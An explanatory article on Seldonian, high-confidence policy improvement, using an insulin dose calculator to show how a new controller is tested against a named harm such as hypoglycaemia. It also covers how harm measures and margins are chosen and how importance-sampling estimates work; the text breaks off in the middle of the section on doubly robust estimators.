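# Improving an existing controller with a statistical limit on a named harm

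## The problem and what the guarantee says

A bolus insulin calculator is a rule for deciding how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. The right settings differ from person to person, and a doctor's first guess at them may be poor. A learning system could use records of past days to propose better settings, but a bad proposal could endanger the patient. High-confidence policy improvement is a family of methods that adopt a proposed rule only if a statistical test on the records shows, at a confidence fixed in advance, that a harm the user has named will not become more frequent. Otherwise the old rule stays in use.

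### One dose, and how it goes wrong

The body of a person with type 1 diabetes makes too little insulin, the hormone that helps cells take up glucose from the blood. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, give the calculator's formula as

dose = (blood glucose − target glucose) / CF + meal size / CR

with glucose in mg/dL, the meal in grams of carbohydrate and the dose in units of insulin. CF is the fall in glucose that one unit brings about, and CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers. The first term corrects a reading that is off target, and the second covers the meal.

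For a reading of 170, a target of 120 and a meal of 60 grams, CR = 10 and CF = 12.5 give a correction of 50 / 12.5 = 4 units and a meal dose of 60 / 10 = 6 units, for a total of 10 units. With CR = 8.5 and CF = 10, the total rises to about 12 units, because both settings are divisors and lower settings mean more insulin. In the simulated patient that Thomas and colleagues studied, the first pair of settings was close to the best available, while the second led to frequent hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood glucose. Settings that are too high give too little insulin. CR = 15 and CF = 20 would give 6.5 units, and glucose would stay too high after the meal (hyperglycaemia).

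Hyperglycaemia can have severe consequences, but hypoglycaemia is more dangerous. Severe episodes can triple a patient's five-year mortality, according to a clinical study that Thomas and colleagues rely on. A diabetologist usually makes an educated guess at CR and CF and revises it at visits every three to six months, and some patients, particularly in poorer countries, cannot see a specialist that often. These limitations have led to interest in adjusting the settings automatically. This is difficult because days vary so much. Meals come at different times and in different sizes, and the same settings can work well one day and badly the next. To map average outcomes in the simulator, the researchers ran 500 days for each pair of settings, far more than any patient could wait for.

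### The vocabulary

A **controller**, called a policy in the research literature, is a rule that turns observations into actions. In the insulin example, it turns a glucose reading and a meal into a dose. An **episode** is one unit of recorded use, here one day of one patient's treatment. The **baseline controller** is the one already in use, and it normally produced the records. A **candidate** is a new controller that the learning system proposes and that has not yet passed the test.

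The **harm measure** is a number computed from each episode that shows how much of the named harm occurred. The simplest version is 1 for a day with hypoglycaemia and 0 for a day without, so its average over many days is the share of days with hypoglycaemia. The **harm limit** is the highest average allowed under the new controller, and is either the baseline's own average or a fixed figure.

Under this arrangement, the user only has to recognise the harm, and the algorithm's designer has to make sure that the algorithm avoids it. A medical researcher can see from a day's glucose trace that the level fell too low, without knowing which calculator settings would make that happen more often in a given patient. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a web page by the group that developed the method, presents this division of work as the main argument for the design.

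### The guarantee

Thomas and colleagues write the requirement in one line:

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the full set of recorded episodes. The learning algorithm, a, takes in a data set and returns a controller, so a(D) is the controller it returns for D. The function g gives a controller's true average harm minus the harm limit. Suppose the limit is the baseline's rate of hypoglycaemia, which is 10% of days. A candidate that would lead to hypoglycaemia on 8% of days has a g of −0.02 and respects the limit, while one at 13% has a g of +0.03 and breaks it. Nobody knows these true averages, so a test is necessary. δ (delta) is the largest probability the user will accept that the procedure returns a controller that breaks the limit. In the insulin experiments it was 0.05.

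The algorithm may also return **No Solution Found**, in which case the baseline controller stays in use. Such a run does not count as a failure, because no candidate has broken the limit.

The probability in this formula comes from the randomness in D. If the patient had eaten different meals in those months, the records would have been different, and the algorithm might have chosen a different controller. For any particular controller, g is a fixed but unknown number, so the controller either breaks the limit or does not. If the same patient lived the same six months a thousand times under the baseline controller, and the algorithm ran once on each of the thousand records, then with δ = 0.05 at most about 50 runs would be expected to return a controller that breaks the limit.

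A patient who receives a new controller therefore cannot conclude that it is safe with 95% probability. δ limits how often the whole procedure goes wrong, and the share of harmful controllers among those it returns can be higher. Suppose the algorithm returned No Solution Found in 900 of the thousand runs and a new controller in the other 100. The guarantee would still hold if 50 of those 100 controllers were harmful. This is an extreme case, and any harmful controller the algorithm returns will tend to exceed the limit only slightly, because a large excess usually shows in the data. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) make a related point in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, that calling a policy "safe" expresses a belief about it given the data, not a property of the policy itself.

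The guarantee also allows some harm to occur. Thomas and colleagues distinguish the chance that a given controller causes harm, such as hypoglycaemia on 10% of days, from the chance that the algorithm returns a controller whose rate of harm is too high. Delta limits only the second. If the baseline causes hypoglycaemia on 10% of days, a candidate that does the same satisfies the constraint.

The guarantee is probabilistic because any finite set of records may be an unlucky sample in which a harmful controller looks harmless. An algorithm that had to rule out this possibility entirely could hardly ever change the controller. Satisfying the constraint is not enough, since a program that always returns No Solution Found does so but is useless. Thomas and colleagues therefore define the designer's task as finding the algorithm that does best on an ordinary measure of performance, among those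 that satisfy the inequality. They call an algorithm that satisfies it *Seldonian*. A *quasi-Seldonian* algorithm has the same design but uses an approximate statistical bound, such as Student's t-test, so δ holds only approximately. The insulin algorithm is quasi-Seldonian because exact bounds tend to need more data than a patient can supply.

The inequality applies to a(D), the controller the algorithm returns, however many others it considered. An algorithm that tested twenty harmful candidates at δ = 0.05 each, and returned any that passed, could return a harmful controller far more often than one time in twenty. Each named harm also has its own δ, so with two harms at 0.05 the chance of breaking at least one limit can reach 0.10. Each δ covers only a single run. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound on the probability of error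 over k repeated runs to kδ, or 1 if that is smaller, so four quarterly updates at 0.05 could carry a risk of up to 0.20.

### Why a penalty in the reward is not enough

The usual way to discourage a harm is to subtract points for it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, searches for the controller with the highest average *reward*, a score computed from what happens. For insulin, Thomas and colleagues used a reward similar to one from earlier diabetes research. Each glucose reading loses points equal to the square of its distance from 6 mmol/L (about 108 mg/dL), divided by 5 if the reading is below 6 and by 10 if it is above. A low reading therefore loses twice as many points as a high reading at the same distance.

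Even with this weighting, the reward can favour more hypoglycaemia. A reading of 3 mmol/L, well into hypoglycaemia, loses 9 / 5 = 1.8 points, while a reading of 12 mmol/L loses 36 / 10 = 3.6. A learner that maximises this reward will therefore accept nearly two extra readings at 3 to avoid one at 12. Doubling the weight on low readings would make the two penalties equal. Finding the weight that just keeps hypoglycaemia at the baseline's level would require knowing how this patient's glucose responds to each setting, and anyone who knew that would not need the learner.

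A synthetic example in the same preprint shows how much the weight matters. The task is to predict job applicants' aptitude from their résumés, with a penalty on the gap between two groups' average prediction errors. A weight of about 4.9 kept the gap to 0.1 on average. Halving the weight let the gap grow well beyond 0.1, and doubling it made the predictions needlessly inaccurate. The researchers could find this weight only because they had invented the population and could draw a thousand fresh data sets from it. A harm limit is easier to choose because it is in units the user understands, such as days with hypoglycaemia per hundred days.

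Even a well-chosen penalty weight doesn't guarantee that the harm stays limited, because nobody tests the resulting controller. The learner estimates reward and penalty from the same limited records and returns whichever controller looks best. With a month of data, a harmful controller may look best by luck, and this kind of learner can't return No Solution Found instead. In the insulin simulations, the version without a safety test often returned settings that increased hypoglycaemia, although its reward penalised low glucose.

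Penalties can still work. When Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students, ordinary regression produced a gap of 0.28 grade points between the average errors for men and for women. A penalty with weight 0.1 reduced the gap only to 0.26, while a weight of 1.0 reduced it to 0.04, within their limit of 0.05. But they had to measure the outcome to learn which weight was adequate, and their error bars suggested that even a weight of 1.0 would exceed the limit more often than δ allowed. Their version with both a penalty and a test stayed within the limit at either weight. It is therefore reasonable to use a penalty to help find a candidate, but the assurance has to come from the test.

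### Where the method comes from

The core statistical method predates the concern with named harms and comes from work on advertising. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) wanted to know how well a new rule for choosing web advertisements would perform before anyone risked money on it. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how one controller would perform from data that another controller produced. Such estimates already existed, but for sequences of decisions they came without any indication of how far off they might be. The paper added a lower confidence bound on the new controller's average reward.

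Later that year the same three authors turned the bound into a procedure for policy improvement. The user picks a minimum level of performance and a δ. The algorithm then returns either a policy or No Solution Found, and the probability that it returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ. Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), set out high-confidence off-policy evaluation as a research problem in its own right.

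These methods protected overall performance. That may be enough for advertisements, where the worst outcome is lost clicks, but it is not enough for insulin. A controller can earn a better average reward by greatly reducing hyperglycaemia while slightly increasing hypoglycaemia, and it would pass a test on the reward alone. In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues let the user supply a second score that measures only the harm, and they applied the same kind of bound to that score. They claimed to offer a general framework in which the user chooses the constraint. They did not claim to have invented this type of guarantee, and they list earlier algorithms that fit the definition for one particular constraint.

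The peer-reviewed version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, appeared in *Science* in November 2019. The name "Seldonian" comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Thomas explains in UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees* that Asimov's robots end up unable to act because they must be certain that they will harm no one, and that Seldon's solution is to reason about safety in probabilities. The insulin work was a simulation study, and Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not ready to try the algorithm on people.

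Researchers have since extended the framework. UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists work on environments that change over time, corrupted training data and machine-checked proofs of the guarantees. Other researchers have tried to reduce the amount of data needed. *SNPL* (2025), for example, guarantees with high probability that chosen "guardrail" measures will not get worse, while using the entire data set for both learning and evaluation. It applies the method to personalised text messages.

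### The steps in order

The UMass Amherst tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* gives the core procedure, which is to divide the data, select a candidate, test it, and return either the candidate or No Solution Found. The steps below also include the work that comes before and after.

1. Name the harm, choose a harm measure that can be computed from every episode, and fix the harm limit and δ before looking at any candidate.
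2. Collect episodes from the baseline controller, along with the probability it gave to each action it took, and work out whether there are enough of them for the test to have a fair chance of passing a good candidate.
3. Set part of the data aside for the safety test.
4. Search the remaining data for a candidate that promises better performance and looks likely to pass. (The insulin study instead tested a short list of 27 candidates, fixed beforehand, on all the data, with a stricter threshold for each.)
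5. Estimate the candidate's average harm from the data set aside, giving more weight to episodes that the candidate would have made more likely.
6. Compute an upper confidence bound on that average, a figure that the true harm exceeds with probability at most δ.
7. Compare the bound with the harm limit. If it lies within the limit, return the candidate; if not, return No Solution Found and keep the baseline controller.
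8. Check that the assumptions behind the bound hold, above all that future episodes will resemble the recorded ones, and keep measuring the harm once a new controller is in use.

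## Defining the harm and the limit to test against

Before the test can run, the user has to define "low blood glucose" as a number that a computer can calculate from each day's record, and set the highest acceptable average for that number. The guarantee covers only that number. If the number measures the wrong thing, a candidate controller can pass at any confidence level and still cause the harm the user wanted to limit.

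### What counts as hypoglycaemia

The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024), a chapter of its yearly Standards of Care, distinguishes three levels of hypoglycemia. Level 1 is a glucose reading below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) but at least 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L). Level 2 is a reading below 54 mg/dL, where the brain begins to run short of glucose and the person must act at once. Level 3 is a severe event in which a person's mental or physical state is so altered that they need someone else's help, whatever the glucose reading.

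The American Diabetes Association also sets goals for time spent low for the many patients who wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that takes a reading every few minutes. Most adults should spend less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL, or about 58 and 14 minutes a day. Older adults should spend less than 1% below 70 mg/dL. The 2026 edition, published as a supplement to the January 2026 issue of *Diabetes Care*, keeps the 4% goal.

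Level 3 events matter most but are the hardest to test for, because they are a small minority of hypoglycaemic events and a glucose trace cannot show whether somebody needed help. The American Diabetes Association describes levels 1 and 2 as strong risk factors for a later level 3 event, which is a good reason to test for level 2 instead. A controller that reduces level 2 events will probably reduce level 3 events too, but δ does not bound the chance that this inference is wrong.

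### Events, time and severity

The simplest harm measure records whether an event occurred each day, but even this requires a definition of an event. *Continuous glucose monitoring demonstrates low risk of clinically significant hypoglycemia*, a study of people with type 2 diabetes in Africa, followed an international consensus that an event begins once glucose has stayed below 54 mg/dL for at least 15 minutes and ends once it has been at 70 mg/dL or above for 15 minutes.

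Small changes to the definition of an episode may matter little. *Exploring the impact of different definitions of level 1 and level 2* used ten weeks of sensor data from 599 people on insulin. One definition (3.8 mmol/L or lower for 15 minutes) gave 5.14 episodes a week and another (3.9 or lower for 20 minutes) gave 4.76, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rate is more of a problem for a yes/no measure, because at about five episodes a week many days contain at least one, and a day with four counts the same as a day with one. A candidate controller could make the bad days much worse without changing the measure. Level 2 events are rarer, so a yes/no measure loses less information about them, but rare events also take more days to count.

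Time spent in the harmful state, such as minutes below 54 mg/dL, avoids this and is in the same units as the clinical goals. But most days contribute little or nothing to the total, and a few contribute a great deal. *Safety and Performance of the Tandem t:slim X2 with Control-IQ*, a trial of an automated insulin pump in young children, treated time below 60 mg/dL as skewed and used a rank-based test instead of a t-test to compare it. A Seldonian algorithm can't easily make the same switch, because its guarantee is about the average, which a rank-based test doesn't test.

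Counting minutes below 54 also treats a reading of 53 the same as a reading of 35. A severity score corrects this with a penalty that grows as glucose falls, but the result is no longer in familiar units. A doctor can say whether hypoglycaemia on 10% of days is too much, but not whether an average of 5.4 points is. The user then depends on the formula, which may not measure what its name suggests.

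### The harm score in the insulin experiments

Thomas and colleagues used a severity score, taken from the half of their reward that penalises low glucose. Each reading below 6 mmol/L adds

(bg′ − 6)² / 5

to the day's harm, where bg′ is the reading in mmol/L, and readings of 6 or above add nothing. The preprint describes this as a measure of "the prevalence of hypoglycemia". But 6 mmol/L is about 108 mg/dL, well inside the range of 70 to 180 that clinicians aim for, so the score penalises normal readings as well as low ones.

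A reading of 100 mg/dL (5.55 mmol/L) is healthy and has a penalty of 0.45² / 5, or about 0.04. A reading of 60 (3.33 mmol/L) is a true low and has a penalty of 2.67² / 5, or about 1.43. Thirty-six readings at 100 have a total penalty of about 1.46, slightly more than one reading at 60. If a candidate raised those 36 readings to 108 and added one reading at 60, its score would improve even though it had caused a low that the baseline had not. At 80 mg/dL, which is within the association's goal for glucose before a meal, just three readings have a larger total penalty than one at 60.

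The table compares four invented days, with a reading every three minutes. Readings not mentioned are 108 mg/dL or above. The last column uses a later version of the score.

| Day | Any reading below 70? | Minutes below 70 | Preprint's score | Toolkit's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes at 80 | No | 0 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 15 minutes at 60 | Yes | 15 | 7.1 | 19.1 |
| 15 minutes at 45 | Yes | 15 | 12.3 | 74.4 |
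| 2 hours at 60 | Yes | 120 | 57.0 | 152.9 |

The day without any hypoglycaemia gets a worse score in the preprint than the day with 15 minutes of it. The experiments' "prevalence" results are therefore about this score, not about how often lows occurred. In the simulated patient, the score and true hypoglycaemia both rose when CR was much too small. But a candidate usually differs only a little from the baseline, and for small differences the score can fall while the number of lows rises.

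The later version comes from *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, a Seldonian Toolkit tutorial with code. It still starts at 108 mg/dL, but the code takes the fifth power of the distance from 108 instead of the square (the printed formula leaves out the exponent). One reading at 60 now counts as much as 7,776 readings at 100, which is more than 16 days of readings. Readings near 100 therefore hardly matter any more, though 15 readings at 80 still outweigh one at 60.

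The simulation stops if glucose falls below 36 mg/dL or rises above 350 mg/dL, and in both cases the tutorial's code fills the rest of the day with the largest hypoglycaemia penalty. As a side effect, a day that ended because glucose was far too high counts as a day of extreme hypoglycaemia.

A simple repair is to start the penalty at 70 mg/dL, for instance by squaring the distance below 70 and assigning zero to everything above. One reading at 50 would still add as much penalty as four at 60, so a user who cares about the number of lows should test that number as well. A useful check is to compute any proposed score for a few dozen recorded days and ask a clinician to rank the same days from best to worst. If the two rankings disagree, the score needs changing before anyone looks at a candidate.

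### How long an episode should be

An episode must be long enough to contain the harm its actions cause. An insulin dose at dinner can cause low blood sugar after midnight. If the episode ends at midnight, that low is counted in the next day's episode, which may have used different settings. In the insulin experiments each day had its own pair of CR and CF values, so with real patients it would be safer to start each episode just before breakfast.

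Shorter episodes give more data points but not proportionally more information. Treating each meal as an episode would triple the number of data points compared with daily episodes, but insulin from lunch may still be working at dinner, and the usual bounds assume that episodes are independent. Week-long episodes reduce this problem, but six months then provide only 26 data points. A day is a reasonable compromise for insulin.

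The user also needs a rule for missing sensor readings. The American Diabetes Association considers 14 days of sensor data adequate if the sensor was active for at least 70% of that time. The preprint used a daily total, which makes a day with missing readings look safer than it was. The Seldonian Toolkit uses the daily mean instead, which removes this distortion unless the sensor tends to fail when glucose is low.

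### The baseline's average or a fixed cap

In the main version of their algorithm, Thomas and colleagues set the harm limit at the baseline's own average. The user then does not have to know what level of harm is acceptable, only that it should not rise. They also describe a version with a fixed cap. If an episode scores 1 when it goes well and 0 when the harm occurs, the constraint is

g(θ) = 1 − β − (average score under θ)

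where θ is the new controller and β is the cap. The average score is one minus the probability of harm, so g is simply that probability minus β, and g ≤ 0 means that harm occurs in at most a share β of episodes.

A fixed cap can be too loose for some patients and too strict for others. With a cap of 4% of time below 70 mg/dL, a patient whose baseline controller gives 1% could end up with four times as much hypoglycaemia and still be within the cap. For a patient whose baseline gives 8%, a candidate that lowers this to 5% would fail, and No Solution Found would leave the patient at 8%. A limit relative to the baseline handles both patients better, but it also accepts a controller that is as bad as a bad baseline.

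The relative limit adds statistical uncertainty because the baseline's true average is also unknown. The preprint's algorithm accounts for this by bounding the baseline's average as well as the candidate's. The Seldonian Toolkit simulated 5,000 days under the baseline and treated the resulting average harm, about 5.4, as exact. This can't be done with a real patient's data, because no patient has nearly fourteen years of records.

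### Why a candidate that changes nothing usually fails

With a zero margin, the limit is the baseline's average with nothing added. Suppose the baseline causes hypoglycaemia on exactly 10% of days, and so does a candidate. The candidate respects the limit. To pass, however, its upper confidence bound has to be 10% or lower, and a valid bound at δ = 0.05 falls below the true value in at most 5% of data sets. Write H for the candidate's true harm, U for the upper bound and L for the limit. When H = L, and leaving aside exact ties,

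Pr(pass) = Pr(U ≤ L) = Pr(U ≤ H) ≤ δ

The candidate passes at most one time in twenty. More data do not improve its chances, because the bound gets closer to 10% but does not fall below it any more often.

In the insulin experiments, a candidate with unchanged harm had an even smaller chance of passing, at most about 0.4%, to the extent that the approximate bounds held. The algorithm divided δ equally among 28 bounds, one for each of the 27 candidates and one for the baseline, which gave each about 0.0018. A candidate with unchanged harm could pass only if its own bound or the baseline's was wrong.

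A candidate can therefore pass regularly only if it actually reduces the harm or the user tolerates some increase. This is a serious restriction for an insulin calculator. Most doctors would welcome a controller that greatly reduces hyperglycaemia without changing hypoglycaemia, but with a zero margin it would nearly always fail.

### Choosing a margin

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they want to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one, because no trial can prove that two treatments are exactly equal. In a **non-inferiority trial**, researchers fix a margin in advance and succeed if the confidence bound rules out the new treatment being worse than the old one by more than that margin. A safety test with a margin works the same way. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a candidate with 10% harm is as far from the maximum allowed harm as a candidate with 8%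 harm and no margin.

Justifying the size of the limit is hard. *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*, a trial in young people with type 1 diabetes, allowed time in the target range to be 5 percentage points (72 minutes a day) lower, citing an international consensus on what difference is clinically meaningful. That margin may be sensible for time in range, but it would be far too large for time in hypoglycaemia, where the goal is to stay below 4% in total.

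Another approach is to add an allowance to a reference figure. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System*, a study of an insulin pump, set the ceiling for time below 54 mg/dL at 0.86% + 2.0% for adults and 0.71% + 2.0% for ages 7 to 17. The adult ceiling of 2.86% is about 41 minutes a day, more than three times the reference figure and nearly three times the association's goal. A pump could meet that criterion with far more hypoglycaemia than the guidelines recommend, so meeting it would be weak evidence of safety.

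A better starting point is how far the patient is below the clinical goal of spending less than 1% of the time below 54 mg/dL. Someone at 0.4% could accept a margin of 0.3 percentage points, or about four minutes a day, and still meet the goal. Someone at 1.2% already exceeds it, so the test should require a reduction. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* similarly divided patients by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months. For patients with HbA1c above 8%, the main aim was to lower it, and time below 70 mg/dL only had to be non-inferior. For those at 8% or less, the aim was to show a reduction in time below 70 mg/dL.

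Margins can also add up if each new controller becomes the baseline for the next update. Four updates with a margin of 0.3 points each could then raise the harm by 1.2 points without breaking any single limit. Measuring every update against the original baseline prevents this.

### Delta and several harms

The margin is the amount of extra harm the user tolerates, and δ is how often the procedure may exceed that margin. Thomas and colleagues explain their choice of 0.05 by saying that safety is critical, but 0.05 is also the usual convention in statistics and is not based on an estimate of how harmful hypoglycaemia is. A smaller δ makes sense when the harm is irreversible or would take long to notice. A smaller δ also requires more data, because a t-test bound from a large sample lies about 1.64 standard errors above the estimate at δ = 0.05 and 2.33 at δ = 0.01.

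When the user names several harms, the sum of their δ values is a worst-case bound on the chance of returning a candidate that breaks any of the limits, and the bound can sometimes be lower. Suppose δ is 0.01 for time below 54 mg/dL and 0.05 for time above 250 mg/dL, and one candidate is tested for both harms on data not used to choose it. A candidate that breaks either limit is returned only if it passes the test for that limit, so the chance of returning it is at most the larger of the two values, 0.05, rather than their sum, 0.06.

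The bigger drawback is that a good candidate has to pass every test. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests, and the results are independent, it passes all four only 41% of the time. Some combinations of limits are also impossible to meet. In the preprint's synthetic hiring example, no predictor could keep the two groups close in both average prediction and average error. An algorithm given both constraints should nearly always return No Solution Found, so the user at least learns that the demands may conflict.

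### What an average can hide

Suppose a clinic uses one controller for 100 patients, each of whom has hypoglycaemia on 10% of days. A candidate controller reduces this to 7% for 80 of them and raises it to 18% for the other 20. The average falls to 9.2%, so with enough data the candidate will pass, although a fifth of the patients are much worse off. The same can happen within a single patient's records if workdays improve and days with exercise get worse.

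A separate limit for each group addresses this problem if the user knows which groups to name. The grade-prediction experiment used a similar limit, on the gap between men and women. The limit made the predictions slightly less accurate overall, but there were enough students that the algorithm still returned a solution every time. In the clinic, the 20 patients would supply only a fifth of the records. If their days vary as much as everyone else's, the bound on their harm would be more than twice as far from the estimate as a bound for the whole clinic.

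The group covered by the average also matters. Thomas and colleagues imagine a predictor that predicts every male applicant will graduate and is always correct for female applicants. It makes no errors for either sex among applicants who would graduate, so it would satisfy a limit on errors in that group. Among all applicants, if half of the men would graduate, it overrates men by about 0.5 on average and doesn't overrate women.

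An average can also hide rare bad days. If a baseline gives 10 minutes below 54 mg/dL every day, and a candidate gives 5 minutes on 29 days and two hours on the thirtieth, the candidate has the lower average (8.8 minutes). Yet most people would consider it more dangerous. The easiest protection is to define a bad day as an event, such as "more than 30 minutes below 54", and limit how often it happens. This is a yes/no measure, so the same test applies. The *Safety and Performance of the Tandem t:slim X2 with Control-IQ* trial did something similar for patients. Its main outcome was the number of children who spent less than 6% of the time below 70 mg/dL and less than 40% above 180, so very good results in some children could not make up for poor results in others.

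An event of this kind does not distinguish 31 minutes from five hours. A limit on the average of the worst 5% of days (known as conditional value at risk) does, but six months of records contain only nine such days, so their average is very uncertain. The preprint mentions variance as another quantity that a Seldonian algorithm could limit. Variance is an imprecise measure of harm, because it can rise when some days become better than usual, and it is zero for a controller that causes the same moderate harm every day. For most users, a limit on the average together with a limit on the frequency of very bad days will be easier to explain and test.

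## Estimating a new controller's harm from the old controller's records

The safety test needs the candidate's average harm, but the records only show what happened under the baseline controller. One option is to fit a model of the patient to the records and run the candidate in the model. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a model can have errors that are hard to measure from the data, which makes its estimates hard to trust. High-confidence methods instead use importance sampling, which needs no model of the patient. It gives more weight to the recorded days on which the candidate would have been more likely to take the recorded actions.

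### Reweighting the recorded days

Suppose the baseline chooses a low or a high dose once a day, each with probability 0.5. Hypoglycaemia follows 2% of low doses and 10% of high doses, though the learning system is not given these rates. A candidate would give the low dose with probability 0.8 and the high dose with probability 0.2.

Write p_c(a) for the probability that the candidate takes action a, p_b(a) for the probability that the baseline takes it, and h(a) for the average harm that follows. The candidate's average harm is

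Σ p_c(a) · h(a)

where the sum runs over all actions. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_b(a) leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ p_b(a) · [p_c(a) / p_b(a)] · h(a)

This second form is an average over actions as the baseline takes them, which is what the records contain. The only difference from the baseline's own average is the ratio in brackets, the **importance weight**. The estimate from n recorded days is therefore

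(1/n) · Σ wᵢ · hᵢ

where hᵢ is the harm recorded on day i and wᵢ is the weight of the action taken that day. In the example the weights are 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for a low dose and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for a high dose. The table shows 1,000 days on which doses and harms occur exactly as often as expected.

| Dose | Days | Days with hypoglycaemia | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 10 | 1.6 | 16 |
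| High | 500 | 50 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | | 36 |

The baseline's rate is 60 / 1,000 = 6%. The candidate's estimated rate is 36 / 1,000 = 3.6%, which matches its true rate, 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many possible sets of records equals the candidate's true average harm. A single estimate can still be far off, and how far depends on the candidate. For the candidate above, the records are about as informative as the same number of days of running the candidate itself. A candidate with the opposite preference (0.2 low, 0.8 high) would cause hypoglycaemia on 8.4% of days, and the weight of 1.6 would apply to the days when harm is most common. Estimating this candidate's harm from the records would take about 1.6 times as many days as running it would, for the same accuracy.

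### How the weights grow with the number of decisions

Most episodes contain several decisions. The probability of a whole day's record is a long product. Some of its factors are the controller's probabilities of giving each dose, and the others describe the meals and the body's response to them. The patient is the same under both controllers, so the second group of factors cancels when one probability is divided by the other. For a day with three meals the weight is

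w = [p_c(a₁|s₁) / p_b(a₁|s₁)] × [p_c(a₂|s₂) / p_b(a₂|s₂)] × [p_c(a₃|s₃) / p_b(a₃|s₃)]

where s is what the controller observed before each dose, such as the glucose reading and the meal size. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, use the same product for advertising, with all of one user's visits as an episode. Because the cancelled factors never enter the calculation, nobody has to know how this patient's glucose responds to insulin.

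The drawback is that ratios multiply, so a ratio of up to 2 per meal gives a weight of up to 8 for a three-meal day. Treating thirty days as one episode could produce a weight as high as 2 to the power 90, or about 10²⁷. Under the baseline the weights average exactly 1, so enormous weights must be extremely rare and most of the others close to zero.

For example, a candidate that always gives the low dose has a ratio of 2 at a meal where the baseline gave the low dose and 0 at a meal where it gave the high one. A three-meal day has a weight of 8 if all three doses were low, which happens on one day in eight, and 0 otherwise. A thirty-day episode has a weight of 0 unless all 90 doses were low, which in practice never happens. The estimated harm would therefore be zero in virtually every set of records, however dangerous the candidate was. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because the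 estimate would be extremely high in a tiny share of possible sets of records.

The *effective sample size* is a useful warning sign. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) describes it as roughly the number of episodes under the candidate that would be as informative as the recorded ones. For the candidate with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a thousand days with one dose each have an effective sample size of about 735. With three doses a day, it falls to about 400. With month-long episodes, it would take about a trillion recorded months to match one month under the candidate. The effective sample size depends on which actions happened to occur and, as the paper points out, is hard to turn into a confidence bound. It also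 doesn't depend on which days had the harm. But a very low value is a good reason to stop before computing anything else.

### Making the estimate less noisy

The simplest improvement is to weight each part of the day separately. A low between breakfast and lunch cannot result from the dinner dose, so the dinner ratio adds only noise to it. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the minutes below 54 mg/dL after breakfast, lunch and dinner, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the ratios for the three doses, the *per-decision* estimate for one day is

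r₁·h₁ + r₁·r₂·h₂ + r₁·r₂·r₃·h₃

With ratios of up to 2, the largest weights for the three intervals are now 2, 4 and 8 instead of 8 for each. The estimate remains unbiased, and Theocharous and colleagues used it in most of their applications because it varies less. It requires a harm measure that can be split into parts with known times. For a yes/no measure, the user can assign the harm to the interval in which the day's first low began. The last interval is still weighted by the full product of the ratios, and with insulin that interval includes the night. Jiang and Li note that the noise can still grow exponentially over long episodes.

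A second change is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of days. Ordinary importance sampling can give impossible results. Suppose the candidate always gives the low dose, the baseline gave it on 6 of 10 days, each of those 6 days has weight 2, and all 6 had hypoglycaemia. The ordinary estimate is 6 × 2 / 10, or hypoglycaemia on 120% of days. The *self-normalised* estimate is 12 / 12, or 100%. It always lies within the range of the recorded harms and usually varies less than the ordinary estimate.

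The self-normalised estimate is biased. With a single recorded day, the weight cancels and the estimate equals that day's harm, whatever the candidate would have done. Small data sets tend to pull the estimate towards the baseline's average, and so to understate the harm of a candidate that increases it. The bias disappears as data accumulate, but the standard confidence bounds require an unbiased estimate. Kuzborskij and colleagues derived a bound that allows for the bias. Their result covers single decisions with known baseline probabilities and assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns the reward. Several doses before the same meal can avoid hypoglycaemia, so the bound does not transfer directly to insulin.

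*Control variates* deal with another source of noise. Suppose every day has a harm score of 5 whichever dose the patient takes, and the baseline happened to give the low dose on 55 of 100 days. For the candidate that always gives the low dose, the ordinary estimate is 55 × 2 × 5 / 100 = 5.5, although its harm is exactly 5. The error comes entirely from the chance excess of low doses. Subtracting a constant t from each day's harm before weighting, and adding it back afterwards, reduces this error:

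t + (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · (hᵢ − t)

With t = 5, the estimate is exactly 5. The constant t introduces no bias if the user fixes it without looking at the records used for the estimate. The best choice is close to the candidate's true average. Since that is unknown, the baseline's average from earlier data is a reasonable substitute. The method helps most when the average harm is large compared with its day-to-day variation. It helps little with a yes/no measure of a rare harm, because the average is already close to zero.

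A *doubly robust* estimator replaces the constant with the predictions of a model. For a single decision, the estimate from one day is

m_c + w · (h − m_a)

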